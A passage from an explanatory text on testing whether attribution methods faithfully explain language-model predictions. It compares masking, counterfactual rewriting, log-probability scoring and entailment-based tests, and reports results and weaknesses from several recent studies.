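The two methods that did best on GPT-2 did worse than random on Mistral. SyntaxShap beat random on both models, but when Mistral was given only the words SyntaxShap ranked highest, its original top ten predictions still lost most of their probability. This may be partly due to the removal method, which hides words by setting the model's attention to them to zero. Amara and colleagues found little difference when they inserted random words instead, but random words also make a strange sentence.

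### Rewriting the highlighted words

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, replaces masking with rewriting. A second language model, the editor, rewrites only the words that the attribution ranks highest, with the aim of changing the next word the first model predicts.

1. Find the model's top word and the runner-up, and attribute the model's preference for the first over the second.
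2. Mask the top-ranked 10% of the text.
3. Have the editor fill the gaps in a way that favours the runner-up.
4. If the model's top word stays the same, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The score is the average share of the text masked, and lower is better. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained the editor by hiding between 5% and 50% of the tokens in labelled texts and having it restore them, given the label.

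They tested a Gemma model with two billion parameters in two versions, one fine-tuned for each task and one that follows general instructions. To check for strange inputs, they counted the altered texts that the model found less probable than 99% of the original ones. For film-review sentences, with words ranked by the size of their gradients, the shares were:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | General model |
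|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, three editors | 0.4% to 1.1% | 1.4% to 8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Attention set to zero | 0.1% | 80.9% |

The check flagged nearly all the masked texts as abnormal for the general model, which strongly supports rewriting text instead of masking it. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring, because the check itself may have failed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect such changes.

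The attribution methods differed only modestly. With one editor and the fine-tuned model, flipping the label of a film review required masking an average of 33.5% of the text under the gradient ranking, compared with 44.6% under a random ranking and 45.7% under integrated gradients. With the general model, the averages were 40.8% for the best method and 44.8% for random. On news articles, no method was consistently better than random with the general model. Texts whose label never flips count as 50%, which brings all the averages closer together.

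In all these tests the next word was a class label, such as "positive" or "negative", so synonyms were not a problem. In open-ended text, the model's second choice is often a synonym of its first, and an editor could flip the prediction from "big" to "large" by changing almost anything in the input. Testers who use the method on such text should choose a rival word with a clearly different meaning.

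### Scoring a whole passage

To score a passage, the tester normally doesn't let the model write a new one. The model reads the altered prompt followed by the original passage, and the tester records the probability it gives each original token. For a prompt x and a passage y of T tokens,

ln p(y | x) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Plain probabilities are too small to be useful for a passage of 100 tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the whole passage has a probability of about 2 in ten billion, so the confidence drop can't be larger than that. The change is easier to see in the natural log-probability, which falls by about 13.4 if removing part of the input lowers each token's probability to 0.7.

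The tester can report the total fall or divide it by the number of tokens. For one passage, both rank attribution methods in the same order. Over a dataset they may not, as in this invented example with two answers:

| Method | Total fall, 5-token answer | Total fall, 50-token answer | Average total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.35 |
| B | 1.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 0.20 |

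B scores better on the total because long answers dominate it, while A scores better on the per-token average, which gives the short answer as much weight as the long one. Averaging also hides local effects. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the log-probability of the birthplace in a 200-token biography by 6 and affects nothing else, the per-token fall is 0.03. A tester who cares about the birthplace should score it alone.

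The score for part of a passage depends on the original text before it, which the model also receives as input. Once "Vienna" has appeared, the model may not need the prompt to predict it again. The total is still correct for the whole passage, but the score for a later sentence measures only what the prompt adds to the preceding text. The same applies when a test of written reasoning scores an answer that comes after the reasoning.

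*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a perturbation curve from passage probabilities by replacing whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-text tokens. Its graph-based method improved on the underlying attributions in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets. This is weaker evidence than 40 independent comparisons would be, because they combine five attribution methods, two models, two datasets and two related ways of scoring the same kind of curve. End-of-text tokens in the middle of a prompt are also an unusual input.

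Entropy is harder to extend to a passage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible passages of ten tokens, so nobody can calculate the entropy over all of them. Averaging the entropy at each position of the original passage is practical, but it gives little information about other passages the model might have written. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, estimate the variety of responses instead. They replace one prompt token with each of its likely alternatives, generate a new response each time, and compute the entropy of the resulting collection. Two responses count as the same only if every token matches, so "big" and "large" are again different outcomes.

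### The May 2026 comparison

Shilpika and colleagues also propose an attribution method based on passage probabilities. The score of prompt token i is

A_i = ln [ p(y | x) / p(y | x with token i unknown) ]

The denominator is a weighted average over every token in the vocabulary at position i, with each token weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. The score is therefore the fall in the response's log-probability when the original token is replaced with realistic alternatives instead of a mask. A negative score means that other tokens would, on average, have made the response more probable.

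They compared this method with five others, including LIME and occlusion, on six models and seven prompts. They measured infidelity, normalised AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, all using the log-probability of a fixed response. They report that their method was the best or close to the best in most cases.

The result is encouraging but weak, because the comparison used only seven prompts and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and it had no random baseline. The attribution also measures nearly the same quantity as the tests, which gives it an advantage, much as word omission has an advantage when the test removes single words. Shilpika and colleagues cite normalised AOPC but describe it as the plain average drop, without the rescaling that makes models comparable. Rescaling matters more for log-probabilities because they have no lower limit and usually fall further for longer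 responses.

Their method also takes a lot of computation because it sums over the vocabulary, although limiting the sum to the most probable tokens might help. More generally, log-probabilities computed on graphics processors can vary slightly between runs, even when the prompt and response are identical. A tester should score the unaltered input several times and ignore drops no larger than that variation.

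### Keeping the amount of text equal

Soft removal can reward an attribution method simply for giving high scores in general, and in January 2026 Huang and Chan proposed a correction. In their version, the model keeps the vector for token i with probability s_i, its attribution on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise receives zeros. With m tokens, the expected number kept is s_1 + … + s_m. The test then measures the Hellinger distance Δ between the original and altered distributions over the vocabulary:

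soft sufficiency = max( 0, Δ_blank − Δ_kept ) / Δ_blank

soft comprehensiveness = Δ_removed / Δ_blank

Here Δ_blank is the distance for a blank input, and higher is better for both. On film reviews with a Llama model, the uncorrected sufficiency scores largely followed the amount of text kept:

| Attribution | Expected tokens kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, their own method | 62 | 0.138 |
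| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most text. The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The first keeps 1.3 tokens on average and the second keeps 2. For π = 0.5, the second method needs no change, and the first needs α = 0.5, which takes the square root of each score and makes the two sets identical. The uncorrected test would have rated the methods differently, even though their scores differ only in scale.

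A score of exactly zero stays zero for any positive α. If 80% of an attribution's scores are zero, the tester can't keep more than 20% of the text by adjusting α, and needs a rule for such cases.

Huang and Chan repeated the corrected test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws at each value, and used the area under the resulting curve. For generated passages, they scored every fifth token and averaged the results. Random attributions now had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, at 0.427 on Llama and 0.365 on Mistral. The real methods scored 0.459 to 0.505 on Llama and 0.419 to 0.467 on Mistral, and none of them was clearly best.

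The comprehensiveness results are less convincing. Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average on both models. On Mistral its lead over the random baseline was small (0.520 against 0.499), and two established gradient methods did worse than random. On Llama it scored 0.919 against 0.779, but a score of 2.398 on one dataset of yes-or-no questions dominates that average. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT.

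The real methods also beat random only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context or the attributions rank the top words badly.

Their objection may apply to earlier results, including those in *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025). *Noiser* adds the two uncorrected soft measures and reports the logarithm of the sum's ratio to a random baseline, so zero means no better than random. For passages, it averages the score over ten generated tokens. On sentences that end in a known fact, its noise-based method averaged 1.81 over six models, and the next best method averaged 0.59. Some of that lead could come from differences in how much text each method keeps, so the comparison is worth repeating with the corrected measures.

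### Tests without probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, but a tester can still remove part of the prompt, generate a new answer and check whether it keeps the original content. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use a simple test of this type. They give a separate, larger language model only the top-ranked half of the words and check whether it predicts the original next word. It did so for 51% of the prompts when occlusion chose the words and 45% when their own method did, so their method's large lead on the soft measures did not appear in this test.

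They rightly class this as a test of plausibility, because the second model may complete the sentence in its own way. Given only "LeBron James" and "sport", it could easily answer "basketball" from memory.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, return to the model under test and work with whole sentences. They pick a sentence in the original response and select the prompt sentences that supposedly led to it. The model then writes two new responses, one from the selected sentences alone and one from the rest of the prompt. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, rates how well each new response supports the original sentence:

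gap = rating with only the selected sentences − rating with the selected sentences removed

The first rating is their sufficiency score and the second is their comprehensiveness score. Both measure how much content remains, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are better. This is the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' scores.

In an August 2026 study, models wrote biographies from lists of single facts. The table gives results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, averaged over three random seeds. The last column is for the same test using the log-probability of the original sentence, scaled so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt scores 1.

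| Who or what selects the sentences | Rating, selected only | Rating, selected removed | Entailment gap | Log-probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their trained interpreter | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Word matching | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| The Llama model itself | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.180 |

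Simple word matching has by far the largest gap in log-probability but a small one in entailment. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to exact wording, because a prompt that contains the right words makes the original sentence more probable, whereas entailment also counts paraphrases. Entailment therefore suits a reader who cares about content, and it avoids the problem of synonyms such as "big" and "large".

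On Llama, the interpreter did better than the model's own choice of sentences. But on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the model's own choice had the larger entailment gap, 0.289 against the interpreter's 0.228.

The number of selected sentences needs to be controlled here as well. Splitting the prompt into two random halves gives an expected gap of zero, because neither half is better on average. The random gap of −0.244 suggests that the random baseline usually selected less than half of the prompt. A method that selects more sentences gains an advantage from that alone. Random sets should match each explanation in size, as the word sets in *ICE* do.

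Another weakness of the rating is that it compares only support with contradiction and leaves out the entailment model's probability for "neutral". Suppose a new biography doesn't mention the birthplace, and the entailment model gives a probability of 0.98 to neutral, 0.015 to support and 0.005 to contradiction. The rating is 0.015 / 0.020 = 0.75, even though the birthplace is no longer mentioned. Using the probability of support alone would give 0.015.

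This weakness may partly explain why the ratings in the table stay so high after the selected sentences are removed. Rezaee and colleagues give another reason, that models can write plausible text from memory. Their instructions told the models to use only the listed facts, but an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training. If a sentence in the prompt says a famous composer was born in Vienna and the model also remembers this from training, removing the sentence may not change the output, even if the model relied on it for the original response, because the tester can't mask the model's memory.

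A tester can measure the effect by giving the model only the person's name and asking for the biography. If the model still gives the birthplace, a removal test can't establish where the model got it. Invented people with invented facts make a cleaner test, although a model may still guess a common birthplace correctly.
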